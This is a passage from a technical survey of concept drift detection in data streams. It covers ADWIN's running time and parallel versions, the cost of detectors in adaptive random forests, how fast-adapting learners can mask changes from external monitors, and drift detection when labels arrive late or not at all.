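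A payment processor that handles 1,000 payments per second receives 31 examples in 31 milliseconds, but a sensor that sends one reading per hour takes more than a day to produce them. The shortcut has no benefit for the slow stream, because a computer can easily run one test per hour. An interval of 1 is therefore better for slow streams, although more frequent tests also give ADWIN more chances to raise a false alarm.

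### Running ADWIN in parallel

Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues measured where the original implementation of ADWIN spends its time when it tests for change after every value, in *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* (2018). Testing took 97.8 percent of the time, merging buckets 1.7 percent and adding new values 0.5 percent. Given these shares, testing only after every 32nd value would make the program about 19 times as fast.

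Grulich and colleagues kept the frequent tests and looked for other ways to speed them up. They tried three versions on a machine with a laptop processor (an Intel Core i5-4210U) and 8 gigabytes of memory:

- A rewritten single-thread version stores the buckets in circular arrays, which avoids a lot of copying. It was 5 times as fast as the original.
- Half-Cut ADWIN uses two threads, which start testing at opposite ends of the histogram and meet in the middle. It was 10 times as fast as the original.
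- Optimistic ADWIN uses one thread to add new values and another to test a copy of the histogram. If the second thread finds a change, the shortened copy replaces the main histogram, and the program adds the values that have arrived in the meantime. This version was 274 times as fast as the original.

Much of Optimistic ADWIN's speed comes from testing less often. The first thread never waits for a test to finish, so many values can arrive between one copy and the next. At five million values per second, 50 arrive in 10 microseconds. It is called optimistic because it assumes that changes are rare. The benchmark suited this assumption well because the input was a constant value, so the second thread never found a change.

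Detection was fast in all the new versions. Half-Cut ADWIN had the shortest delay between adding a value and finishing the test, and even Optimistic ADWIN took less than 15 microseconds. Testing after every value in a stream of 100 payments per second would therefore use less than 0.15 percent of one processor core's time. Parallel ADWIN is useful mainly for streams with at least tens of thousands of values per second, or for programs that run many detectors.

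*Optimizing ADWIN for steady streams* (2022) points out that nobody had checked whether the faster versions of ADWIN detect drift as accurately as the original, or compared their memory use. It makes both comparisons and adds a new version, ADWIN++, which limits the size of the window by dropping buckets. ADWIN++ reduced memory use, measured by the size of the window, by about 80 percent, with no loss of accuracy and shorter detection delays. But a much shorter window has only slightly fewer buckets to store. Shortening a window from a million values to 200,000 reduces the number of buckets from 76 to 67.

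### Detectors and trees in a forest

An adaptive random forest of 100 trees has 200 ADWIN detectors, because each tree has one for warnings and one for alarms. If each detector's window covers a million values and it tests after every value, the forest makes about 15,000 comparisons per example. Testing only every 32nd value reduces the average to below 500.

The detectors take up very little memory compared with the trees. *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026) reports an average of 684 nodes per Hoeffding tree in its adaptive random forests. A tree of that size has 342 leaves if every test has two outcomes. If each leaf keeps 100 counts, as it would with ten inputs, five values for each and two labels, the counts take up about 270 kilobytes per tree and 27 megabytes for the forest. The 200 detectors need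 240 kilobytes, less than 1 percent of the memory the counts use.

This ratio reverses in the original Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, where an ADWIN window replaces every count. If each leaf has seen about 3,000 examples, each window has around 40 buckets, and the leaves of a single tree need about 22 megabytes instead of 270 kilobytes.

Assis and colleagues also measured processing time and peak memory for several ensembles of 100 trees, on an Intel Core i7-12700H with 16 gigabytes of memory. The streams included 24 synthetic ones with a million examples each. The adaptive random forest and Streaming Random Patches, which both train background trees after warnings, used more processor time and memory than ARTE (Adaptive Random Tree Ensemble), which resets a tree after an alarm. On the synthetic streams, three quarters of the Streaming Random Patches runs took longer than three quarters of the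 ARTE runs. Some of this difference is unrelated to drift, because ARTE also saves time by choosing split points at random instead of checking every candidate.

Background trees can use a lot of processing time when a warning is false. The forest trains a background tree until an alarm follows, which may not happen for a very long time if nothing has changed. If every tree has a background tree, the forest does up to twice as much training. Background trees made almost no difference to accuracy in the experiments by Gomes and colleagues, so resetting trees immediately is probably better when processing time is limited.

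Assis and colleagues come closest to measuring the detectors' share of the time. They designed trees in which each leaf has a detector that can trigger a split when the leaf's data change. On real datasets, ARTE took about as long with these trees as with ordinary Hoeffding trees. The detector was HDDM-A, which tests only one cut point in its data, so ADWIN would probably have added more time.

The fastest ensemble in the comparison saved training time because its trees train mostly on examples they misclassified and skip many of the others. The researchers excluded a gradient boosting method because it ran for a week on many of the datasets and kept running out of memory.

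### The price of a false alarm

False alarms can be frequent in a forest because every tree has its own detectors. *The Blind Spot Paradox* found that when the detectors tested after every value, an adaptive random forest of ten trees replaced about one tree per 170 examples on streams where nothing had changed. At that rate, a tree lasts about 1,700 examples on average.

These replacements waste little processing time. A new tree trains on the same incoming examples the old one would have used, and it is smaller, so each update is faster. But the forest is less accurate because its trees never have time to grow.

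When a model has to be retrained from scratch on stored data, each false alarm triggers a full training run. Tosi and Theobald designed their detector, OPTWIN, to reduce this waste. OPTWIN finds the best place to split its window in constant time, whereas ADWIN's search takes O(log W). In their experiments, OPTWIN reduced retraining time by up to 21 percent. When retraining takes minutes or hours, avoiding false alarms saves far more time than making the detector faster.

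### Streaming forests on network traffic

Published running times usually cover the whole system, so the detector's share has to be estimated. Carnier, Lahesoo and Fukuda (2025), in *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift*, looked for attacks in network traffic from connected devices such as sensors and cameras. The type of attack changed three times in each stream. Their program, written in Python with the River library, read raw network packets, calculated 25 features and classified each sample. The streaming models used ADWIN and trained on each sample immediately afterwards. The table gives the average speed over 30 runs per model, converted here into time per megabit as well, and the F1 score for detecting attacks:

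| Model | Megabits per second | Milliseconds per megabit | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, never updated | 4.1 | 243 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive random forest | 10.9 | 92 | 0.99 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 17.0 | 59 | 0.91 |
| Naive Bayes | 34.2 | 29 | 0.83 |

Naive Bayes takes 29 milliseconds per megabit in total, so reading the packets and calculating features can't take longer than that. The adaptive random forest takes 92 milliseconds, so it spends at least 63 of them on predicting, training and detecting drift. The measurements don't separate these three tasks.

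The forest that never updates was the slowest, which is surprising because it only has to make predictions. The likely cause is a difference in software or forest size, so the result doesn't show that adaptation saves time in general. Carnier and colleagues write in one place that the adaptive forest's speed was 2.5 times lower than the fixed forest's, but by their own figures it was 2.6 times higher. They don't name the hardware, so the ratios are more useful than the absolute speeds. They consider even the fastest version too slow for real networks and suggest rewriting the program in a faster language.

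### The cost of remembering old concepts

Storing old models takes processing time as well as memory, because the learner has to keep comparing them with new data. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) describes AnDri, a system that stores patterns of normal behaviour and reactivates an old pattern when it returns. Managing these patterns took 49 to 76 percent of the total running time, with higher shares on datasets with more drift. AnDri was still 1.5 to 7 times as fast as SAND, a similar system that regroups its patterns after every chunk of data. AnDri regroups them only when new data stop matching the existing patterns, so in this comparison responding to changes took less time than updating on a schedule.

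Wu and colleagues compared the running time of MICE, their method with stored experts, with that of a simple method that always uses the most recent rows as context. These are the times for a batch of 100 rows on one GPU (the experiments used NVIDIA A800s):

| Method | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|
| Most recent 1,000 rows | 0.22 |
| Most recent 3,000 rows | 0.42 |
| MICE | 1.07 |
| Most recent 13,400 rows | 1.91 |

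MICE takes almost 11 milliseconds per row, compared with 2.2 for the 1,000-row window. Drift detection adds hardly any of this time, because the change test only counts errors in predictions the network has already made. The extra time comes from running the network once for each stored expert and each window, up to 15 times per batch. When MICE closes a segment of the stream, it needs up to 14 more runs to decide whether to merge the segment with an existing expert. The timed version closed a segment every 500 rows instead of at detected changes.

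Merging saves time later by reducing the average number of times MICE runs the network per batch from 14.0 to 9.7. MICE also needs little GPU memory, because it never gives the network more than 1,000 rows at once. Its memory use peaked at 1.0 gigabytes, while the simple method needed between 0.8 and 26.4 gigabytes, depending on window length.

For many streams, a longer window uses processing time better than a store of old concepts does. The 3,000-row window took 60 percent less time than MICE and was more accurate on 21 of 29 real streams. But MICE was 0.31 percentage points more accurate on average, because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drifts. It led by 3.3 to 5.5 points on four streams of insect recordings and by 6.9 points on Rialto, a stream with a daily cycle.

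## Can an adaptive learner hide a change from the detector that monitors it?

An adaptive learner can recover from a change so quickly that a detector monitoring its errors never raises an alarm. This does no harm if the alarm's only purpose is to trigger recovery. But people often need to know about a change even after the model has adapted. A bank whose fraud model has learned to recognise a new scheme still has to close the loophole and warn its customers.

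Process engineers encountered this problem decades ago. In *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, Tsung (2001) explains that automatic controllers in factories compensate for faults and so hide them from the charts that monitor the output. A fault is visible only until the correction takes effect. If nobody finds the cause, the fault can keep coming back or lead to a serious failure.

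Some monitors should not raise an alert when a model recovers. For models that adapt continuously, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitors that alert people only when performance violates a preset criterion. A monitor that has to report every important change needs a different design.

### A race between the forest and the monitor

In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato and three colleagues paired an adaptive random forest of ten trees with a separate monitor. The forest uses its own ADWIN detectors to determine when to replace a tree. The monitor tracks errors in the forest's combined predictions and only alerts people.

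In their basic experiment, each example has two random inputs, and its label depends on whether their sum is above 0. At the change, this boundary moves from 0 to b, which reverses the label of every example whose sum lies in between. A forest that was always right before the change then has an error rate of

Δe = Φ(b/√2) − 0.5

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Moving the boundary to 1.35 raises the error rate by 33 percentage points, and moving it to 4 raises it by almost 50.

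The monitor is a CUSUM detector, which adds up the errors in excess of the normal rate and raises an alarm when the total reaches λ. Its tolerance for small changes, v, is 0.01. While the error rate is raised, each prediction adds Δe − v to the total on average. If the forest recovers after W predictions, the total is about

(Δe − v) · W

The evidence is therefore roughly the excess error multiplied by the length of the error burst. After the recovery, the total slowly falls again.

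A larger change can be harder to detect because the forest recovers from it faster, which shortens the burst. More of the new examples carry the new labels, so the forest's internal detectors react sooner. Minato and colleagues measured the highest total that the evidence reached after changes of different sizes. It averaged 5 for a jump of 3 points, about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, and only 19 for a jump of 50 points. By the formula above, 33 corresponds to about 137 predictions at the full error rate after a 25-point jump, and 19 to about 39 predictions after a 50-point jump. The total fell because doubling the jump shortened the burst by more than two thirds.

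How many changes the monitor detects depends on where its threshold, λ, lies relative to these totals. With λ = 50, it detected fewer than 1 percent of changes of any size. With λ = 25, it missed every change below 11 points and 96 percent of those at 50 points, but only 8 percent of those near 33 points. With λ = 8, it reliably detected changes above 15 points, but a threshold this low causes many false alarms if the model also makes errors in stable periods.

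Random variation can push the total above its average. To allow for this, Minato and colleagues derive a bound for a monitor that starts from zero, which applies when λ is above the expected total:

P(alarm during the burst) ≤ W · exp( −(2/W) · (λ − (Δe − v)W)² )

For a 50-point jump that lasts 39 predictions, this bound guarantees that a monitor with a threshold of 31 misses at least 97 percent of changes. The bound is conservative, since the monitor in the experiment missed 96 percent at a threshold of only 25.

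In detection theory, the usual goal is the shortest average delay at a given false-alarm rate, which makes sense for a change that lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) instead compares CUSUM and two related rules by their probability of detecting a change that ends after an unknown time. An adaptive learner makes a lasting change look brief in its errors, so probability of detection is the better measure here too.

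Older benchmarks could hardly have revealed the problem. The changes in the widely used SEA streams raise the error rate by at most 21 percentage points. In a test of the Page-Hinkley detector with λ = 25, changes of 9 to 25 points were easier to detect in the forest's errors than in a single tree's, because the forest's errors were less noisy. Above 25 points, the detector missed more of the changes in the forest, and at 50 points it missed all of them.

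### Leaf updates and tree replacements

To test whether tree replacement causes the forest's fast recovery, Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams from the moment of the change with four versions of the forest. They froze the first completely. The second could update the counts in its leaves but not replace trees, the third could also replace one tree, and the fourth worked normally.

Leaf updates accounted for 98.6 percent of the reduction in excess errors, the first tree replacement for 0.71 percent, and later replacements for 0.56 percent. These shares depend on the order in which the researchers switched the mechanisms on, and would probably differ if replacement had come first.

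The replacements still made the monitor miss many more changes. With λ = 50 and a jump of 33 points, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest couldn't replace trees, 18 when the forest could replace one, and none when the forest worked normally.

Such a small share can matter this much because the total number of extra errors is large. If the comparison covers 4,000 predictions after the change, a frozen forest would make about 1,320 extra errors, and 0.71 percent of them is about nine. If an alarm requires evidence worth 50 errors, nine errors can easily determine whether the monitor raises one.

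### The same changes with different monitors

Minato and colleagues then ran a larger test on 1,080 synthetic streams, which imitate the returns of four exchange-traded funds at three levels of volatility clustering. Each stream has 8,000 examples and one change, spread over 100 to 1,000 examples. These are the numbers of changes detected:

| Monitor | Model that makes the predictions | Changes detected |
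|---|---|---|
| Page-Hinkley | Plain Hoeffding tree | 932 |
| Page-Hinkley | Forest without internal detectors | 913 |
| Page-Hinkley | Adaptive random forest | 0 |
| Page-Hinkley | Streaming Random Patches | 0 |
| EDDM | Plain Hoeffding tree | 882 |
| EDDM | Adaptive random forest | 0 |
| ADWIN | Forest without internal detectors | 959 |
| ADWIN | Adaptive random forest | 1,063 |

Minato and colleagues attribute ADWIN's success to the fact that it compares two averages and doesn't need to accumulate a fixed amount of evidence. But the streams also suited ADWIN, because the models made no errors before the change. After 4,000 correct predictions, ADWIN's variance-based test with δ = 0.002 raises an alarm if seven of the next 14 are wrong. Page-Hinkley had a threshold of 15, so it needed more than twice as many errors.

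ADWIN loses much of this advantage when the learner already makes errors regularly before the change. If the error rate jumps from 10 to 30 percent after 10,000 stable predictions, ADWIN needs 94 new examples to detect the change, and these contain about 19 more errors than usual. If the learner recovered within 50 examples, ADWIN would usually miss the change too.

The monitors' false-alarm rates also differed. According to Minato and colleagues, matching them would require a setting for ADWIN 45 times more conservative than CUSUM's.

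### Unequal test intervals

Software settings can cause some of this apparent hiding. Minato and colleagues report that in the River library's default configuration, the forest's internal detectors test after every value, while an external ADWIN monitor tests only after every 32nd. The forest can therefore replace a tree and largely recover before the monitor runs a test.

With these unequal intervals, the external ADWIN missed more than half of all changes above 35 points. When both tested after every value, it missed fewer than 5 percent of changes above 30 points. Users can therefore avoid this artefact by changing one setting. The unequal intervals don't explain the Page-Hinkley results, because that detector already checks every value.

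Making the forest's own detectors slower helped Page-Hinkley as well. When they tested only every 32nd value, Page-Hinkley's F1 score on the financial streams rose from 0 to between 0.56 and 0.68, compared with 0.75 to 0.98 on a plain tree. The timing of tree replacements evidently mattered much more on these streams than on the simpler two-input streams used in the ablation, where leaf updates did almost all of the repair. With Streaming Random Patches, slowing the detectors in the same way raised the F1 score to only 0.07 to 0.10.

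### When the forest causes the alarms

On noisy streams, the opposite failure occurs: the detector raises false alarms. Minato and colleagues tested Page-Hinkley on an INSECTS stream with one known, gradual change. The detector raised seven alarms when it monitored a plain Hoeffding tree and 86 when it monitored the adaptive forest.

They attribute the extra alarms to needless tree replacements. Before the changes in the INSECTS streams, the models misclassified 16 to 26 percent of examples, and random variation in these errors can set off the forest's internal detectors. Each false alarm replaces a tree with one that has had little training. The new tree makes more mistakes, which the external monitor flags as a new change.

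This explanation is less certain than the one for missed changes. A single weak tree should rarely matter in a forest of ten, so several replacements would have to happen close together. River's Page-Hinkley detector also raises alarms when errors decrease, so some of the 86 alarms may have occurred because the forest improved.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make it easier for the forest to hide a real change. Even with a threshold that allowed only one false alarm, the share of correct alarms peaked at a third.

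ADWIN's good results did not hold on real data. When it monitored the forest on three INSECTS streams, its F1 scores were 0.48, 0.06 and 0.16. *The Blind Spot Paradox* found its most striking result, that large changes can trigger no alarms at all, only on synthetic streams.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, found another source of false alarms in systems that forecast many steps ahead. Their models predict the next 96 values at every step, so consecutive forecasts are scored on 95 of the same values. A single surprising value can therefore affect 96 scores in a row. In simulations with no change, this overlap raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59. The monitor's guarantee assumed that every order of the scores was equally likely, which isn't true when the forecasts overlap.

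### How to keep the change visible

One remedy is to make the monitor react before the learner has recovered. Minato and colleagues simulate changes of every size that matters and record the peak evidence for each. They choose a threshold that at least 95 percent of the changes of each size would reach, and check that it is high enough to avoid too many false alarms. For jumps of 20 to 40 points, the highest usable threshold was about 22. For jumps below 12 points, no threshold met both requirements. When they extended the range to 50 points, the evidence for the largest changes was so small that the calibration failed in 63 percent of 10,000 resampled datasets. The threshold of 22 comes from the synthetic streams with two inputs, so users would have to repeat the calibration for their own learner and data.

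A monitor that compares windows is an easy replacement if the model is usually right. KSWIN, for example, detected every change in the financial streams. But on random 0s and 1s that included errors before the change, it raised eight or nine false alarms per thousand predictions and detected only 71 percent of changes, compared with 93 percent for CUSUM and 89 percent for ADWIN.

The most dependable way to preserve evidence of a change is to monitor a model that adapts more slowly. In the synthetic tests, Page-Hinkley missed no changes above 25 points when it monitored a forest without internal detectors. But after a 50-point change, that forest was about 74.5 percent accurate, compared with 98.5 percent for the adaptive forest. The forest without detectors was still learning, though more slowly, since a frozen forest would have been right only about half the time.

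A system can avoid this loss by using the adaptive model for its predictions and running the other one only as a reference. That takes extra processing time, though a single Hoeffding tree may be enough for the reference, since Page-Hinkley detected slightly more changes with the tree than with the forest. Someone also has to retrain the reference model after each real change, or its high error rate will hide the next change.

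Han and colleagues provide evidence for monitoring a frozen reference model, using real time series with artificial changes. They compared frozen pretrained forecasting models with versions that an adapter corrected after new values arrived. The adapter adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, while the frozen models' error scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their normal level for 2,000 steps. Within 960 steps of the change, a detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the frozen models' errors, and in none when it monitored the corrected models' errors. The frozen models were also more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons that used only feedback available in practice, so a reference model isn't always less accurate than an adapted one.

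Minato and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, letting the external monitor control the forest's repairs. The system would have to slow or postpone both leaf updates and tree replacements until the monitor raised an alarm. This would preserve the evidence of drift, but users would get worse predictions until then.

A monitor can also track the corrections themselves. Tsung simulated factory processes whose average suddenly shifted by two standard deviations. Each monitoring chart gave a false alarm about once in 370 observations. In one process, a chart of the controller's corrections detected the shift after 7.6 observations on average, while a chart of the output took 40.9. In another, the output chart took 2.9 observations and the corrections chart took 56.2. Tsung therefore recommends monitoring both unless engineers know the process exactly.

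*Learning Parameter Distributions to Detect Concept Drift in Data Streams* (Haug and Kasneci, 2020) applies a similar idea to online learning. Its detector, ERICS, treats each model parameter as uncertain and measures how far the parameter's probability distribution moves at every update. If the distribution is bell-shaped and its width stays constant, a move of one standard deviation counts as 0.5 and a move of a tenth of a standard deviation counts as 0.005. ERICS averages these values over recent updates and raises an alarm when the average rises by more than a threshold. Fast adaptation should help this detector, because it moves the parameters further at each step.

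Haug and Kasneci report better precision and recall for ERICS than for existing detectors, but they demonstrated it on a probit model, a simple classifier with one parameter per input. A forest has no fixed set of parameters to follow. Counting its tree replacements would be a poor substitute, because the forest also replaces trees when nothing has changed, and much of its recovery can happen in the leaves.

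## Can a detector notice a change when labels are late or missing?

A detector that reads the error stream can't score a prediction until its label arrives. If labels come late, every alarm is delayed by the same number of examples, and the learner keeps using its old model in the meantime. Oda measured this with a monitor that needs labels to detect real drift. The monitor took 1,300 examples to detect the change with immediate labels, 2,300 when labels were 1,000 examples late, and 3,300 when they were 2,000 examples late.

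Estimates of how long card fraud labels take to arrive range from a week to 180 days, and labels in some other fields take much longer. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a delay of months to years for insurance claims. In consumer credit, lenders wait for loans to reach the end of their term, which takes 12 to 36 months according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*.

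### A year's wait at a lender

Suppose a lender grants 100 loans a week and learns a year later whether each borrower repaid. Its model has made 10,000 predictions with an error rate of 10 percent when a recession raises the rate to 30 percent. ADWIN's variance-based test needs 94 labelled examples from the new period to detect the change. With immediate labels, it would raise an alarm within a week, after about 19 extra errors. With labels a year late, the lender makes 5,200 more decisions before the first label from the recession arrives, and the model has made about 1,060 extra errors when the alarm is raised.

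Recovery is also slow. At the alarm, the lender has labels for only 94 loans from the recession. A new Hoeffding tree needs 380 examples for its first split, and collecting the rest takes another three weeks. Retraining every night wouldn't help, because the newest labelled loan is always a year old. If conditions change every six months, a model trained on these labels will match the current concept only when an earlier one returns.

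Labels can also arrive in a misleading order. Suppose 10 of every 100 loans default within a few months, while the other 90 count as repaid only after a year. The model predicts that every borrower will repay, so each default is an error. If the lender doubles its lending, defaults double within months, but repayments double only after a year. For a while, 20 defaults arrive for every 90 repayments, and the measured error rate rises from 10 to 18 percent although borrowers are no riskier than before. The lender can avoid this by counting each loan only at the end of its term, but then it can't use early defaults to detect a real change sooner.

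*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* distinguishes this bias from delay alone. If the timing and choice of labels don't depend on the model's decisions or on the labels themselves, the measured error rate is out of date but otherwise sound. Lending rarely meets this condition. Applicants the model rejects never receive a loan, so the lender can't tell when the model has become too strict.

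*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. Its supervised detector raised an alarm when precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by more than 5 percent. With immediate labels, the alarm came soon after the model began to get worse. When labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for this outcome, no alarm came during the simulation. Monitoring the inputs gave no reliable signal either, while precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70.

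### A change that leaves no trace in the inputs

Inputs arrive immediately, so monitoring them is the obvious alternative. But this change is invisible to any monitor that reads only inputs:

- Before: X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = X.
- After: X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = 1 − X.

A model that learned the first rule makes no errors before the change and gets every prediction wrong afterward. But every possible sequence of inputs has the same probability under both rules. A detector that reads only the inputs therefore raises alarms exactly as often after the change as it would have without one, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, however much data it has.

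The argument also covers anything that a fixed model computes from the inputs, such as its predictions and its confidence in them. It doesn't cover a model that keeps training on labels, because that model's predictions contain information about the labels.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this limit for pooled uncertainty scores and tests it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The pooled scores reached an AUROC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but 0.500, the same as chance, when only the labelling changed.

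Outside the laboratory, the inputs and their relationship to the labels often change together. Oda analysed the INSECTS stream with abrupt temperature changes and found that each of its five changes affected both. An input monitor can catch this kind of real drift by detecting the accompanying shift in the inputs.

### Comparing old inputs with new ones

The simplest input monitors test each feature separately, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that KSWIN uses, and raise an alarm if any feature has changed. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of features. With 33 independent features and a significance level of 0.001, it is 3 percent in each round of tests.

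Testing each feature separately also misses changes in how features combine. Suppose large payments used to happen by day and small ones by night, and this pattern reverses. The distributions of amounts and times could both stay the same.

D3 (Discriminative Drift Detector) looks at all features together. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, describe how it works:

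1. It labels the examples in an older window "old" and those in the most recent window "new".
2. It trains a classifier on part of this data to tell the two apart.
3. It tests the classifier on the rest and raises an alarm if the classifier does better than a set threshold.

The Belgian card study used the same idea to compare days. The changes D3 can detect depend on its classifier. As proposed, D3 uses a linear classifier, which would miss the reversal of day and night payments because the average amount and time haven't changed, but a decision tree could detect it.

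IBDD (Image-Based Drift Detector) calculates the mean squared difference between a reference window and the recent one. The data don't have to be images. It estimates how large this difference normally is by repeatedly shuffling the reference data and measuring the differences between the shuffled versions. It signals a change when the new difference is more than two standard deviations from the usual one. If the differences follow a bell curve, a single comparison falls outside these limits by chance about one time in 20.

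### The benchmark by Lukats and colleagues

Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications on detection without labels, but only ten described a suitable detector in enough detail to implement. They tested seven of these on 11 real-world streams. Only INSECTS with abrupt changes had both known change times and stable periods, so it was the only stream on which they could measure detection directly. These are the results for four detectors, each with its best settings:

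| Detector | Changes missed | Average delay | Examples between false alarms | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 60% | 92 | 20,664 | 104.6 |
| BNDM | 0% | 146 | 4,927 | 33.7 |
| SPLL | 20% | 133 | 5,185 | 31.2 |
| IBDD | 40% | 211 | 2,451 | 7.0 |

BNDM tests each feature separately. SPLL fits a mixture of bell curves to the old data and measures how well the new data fit it. The combined score is the time between false alarms divided by the detection delay, multiplied by the share of changes detected. D3 scored highest because its false alarms were rare, although it missed three of the five changes. A bank that wants to investigate every change would do better with BNDM, which found all five.

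All these figures are probably optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues selected the best settings on the same stream they used for the comparison. The changes also suited detectors that monitor inputs, since temperature alters how fast insects beat their wings.

For the other streams, Lukats and colleagues reset a Hoeffding tree at every alarm and measured its accuracy. The tree was most accurate with IBDD on five of the 11 streams, mainly because IBDD could raise alarms most often. In one of those streams, Poker Hands, most examples have the same label as the previous example, so a tree that is constantly reset and learns only from the latest labels does well. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms favoured detectors that rarely raised one. Neither measure shows whether the alarms came at the right time.

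### Reading the model's outputs

A monitor can also ignore input changes that don't affect the model's behaviour. One simple method compares the distribution of recent predictions with that of earlier ones. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model instead. It first trains the main model, called the teacher, on labelled data, then trains a student to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the same inputs. Once the teacher is in use, a Page-Hinkley detector monitors how often the two disagree, which requires no labels. Because the student learned to imitate the teacher on the training inputs, disagreements should become more common when new inputs differ from them.

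Cerqueira and colleagues tested STUDD on 19 streams with random forests as teacher and student. After an alarm, the system bought labels for the most recent window, usually 1,000 examples, and retrained. The table gives average ranks among ten methods, with lower numbers better:

| What triggers retraining | Predictive performance | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed schedule | 4.16 | 9.24 |
| Errors, with all labels at once | 4.34 | 6.24 |
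| Errors, with half of the labels | 4.32 | 5.84 |
| Errors, with all labels late | 4.50 | 5.21 |
| Errors, with half of the labels, late | 6.03 | 5.16 |
| Per-feature tests | 4.50 | 8.58 |
| Distribution of predictions, fixed reference | 5.79 | 4.76 |
| STUDD | 6.97 | 3.50 |
| Nothing (never retrained) | 7.82 | 2.13 |

STUDD used few labels but often missed changes that mattered. On bike-rental data, it did no better than a model that was never updated. STUDD scored 0.02 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of accuracy where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the detector that monitored every error scored 0.31. On an insect stream with abrupt changes in the inputs, both detectors scored 0.79.

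The per-feature tests look as good as an error-based detector with late labels, but they raised alarms almost constantly. On 11 of the 19 streams, they used the same share of labels as retraining after every window. Much of their success therefore came from frequent retraining, which a fixed schedule would also provide.

The model's confidence is another possible signal. PUDD, a detector by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, monitors

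u = 1 − (probability the model gave to the true label)

PUDD needs the true label to compute u, so it has to wait for labels like any error-based detector. But u contains more information than an error recorded as 0 or 1. If the probability of the true label falls from 0.95 to 0.60, a two-class prediction is still correct, but u rises from 0.05 to 0.40. PUDD can therefore signal a change before the error rate changes. It compares histograms of u on either side of every possible split between batches of data. Like KSWIN, it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

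Without labels, a model's confidence can still give an estimate of its accuracy. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* describes CBPE (confidence-based performance estimation), which assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, so that predictions made with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. The first section's payment model errs more often on online payments. If its confidence matches its accuracy, its average confidence drops from 98.2 to 97 percent when online payments surge in December, which correctly implies that the error rate has risen from 1.8 to 3 percent. The method fails completely after the reversal of Y = X, because the model remains fully confident while it gets every prediction wrong.

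### Inputs that move without harm

Input monitors also signal changes that do not hurt a model's performance. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari compared the earlier and later halves of a public dataset of 590,000 card transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent. Of the 428 features, 190 had shifted at a significance level of 0.001, where chance alone would produce fewer than one. He found no consistent loss of performance, so he excluded the dataset from his main experiments.

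Statistical significance is weak evidence that these shifts are large. With 295,000 transactions on each side, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds a significant difference even when the widest gap between the two distributions is only half a percentage point. The absence of harm is also less certain if the check used accuracy, the study's main measure. A model that labels every transaction genuine is 96.5 percent accurate, and would still be after criminals changed their methods.

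Error-based detection didn't work on this dataset either. In 51 of 54 set-ups, ADWIN used up its whole retraining budget on false alarms before the supposed change. Bursts of fraud are a more likely cause of the volatile error stream than the rarity of fraud, which Dasari blames, because rare errors that occur independently produce a less variable stream than common ones.

In other data, a shift in the inputs alone (virtual drift) lowers accuracy. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) introduced artificial changes into several datasets and found that virtual drift significantly lowered accuracy for almost every combination of model and data. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (Vaquet and Hinder, 2026) cites a more recent comparison in which real drift was more harmful than virtual drift on synthetic streams but not on real-world ones. An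 input alarm is therefore a reason to check the model, but isn't enough to decide whether to retrain it.

### Why real and virtual drift are hard to tell apart

Even when every label is available, an error-based detector can confuse a change in the inputs with a change in how the labels depend on them. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues trace this to models that are too simple for the data (*On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, 2023).

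Virtual drift alone can raise a model's error rate from 0 to 50 percent. Suppose payments between $100 and $200 are always fraudulent, all others are genuine, and the model can learn only a single cut-off. At first, all payments are below $200, so flagging everything above $100 makes no errors. Later, payments are spread evenly between $100 and $300. The model now flags all of them, although half are genuine, and the best single cut-off would instead flag everything below $200.

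Conversely, real drift can leave a model's error rate unchanged. This happens, for example, if a model ignores the country of a payment and fraud moves from one country to another with the same volume of similar payments. Hinder and colleagues prove that both kinds of mismatch between drift and error exist for every class of classifiers with limited complexity, apart from trivial cases.

A more flexible model reduces the problem but needs more data. Hinder and colleagues show that detecting real drift amounts to a conditional independence test, which checks whether the label depends on time once the inputs are known. Earlier work had proved that no such test can control false alarms for all possible distributions and still have useful power, so a detector of real drift has to rely on assumptions about the data. Detecting a change in the inputs requires only an ordinary independence test,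 for which general methods exist.

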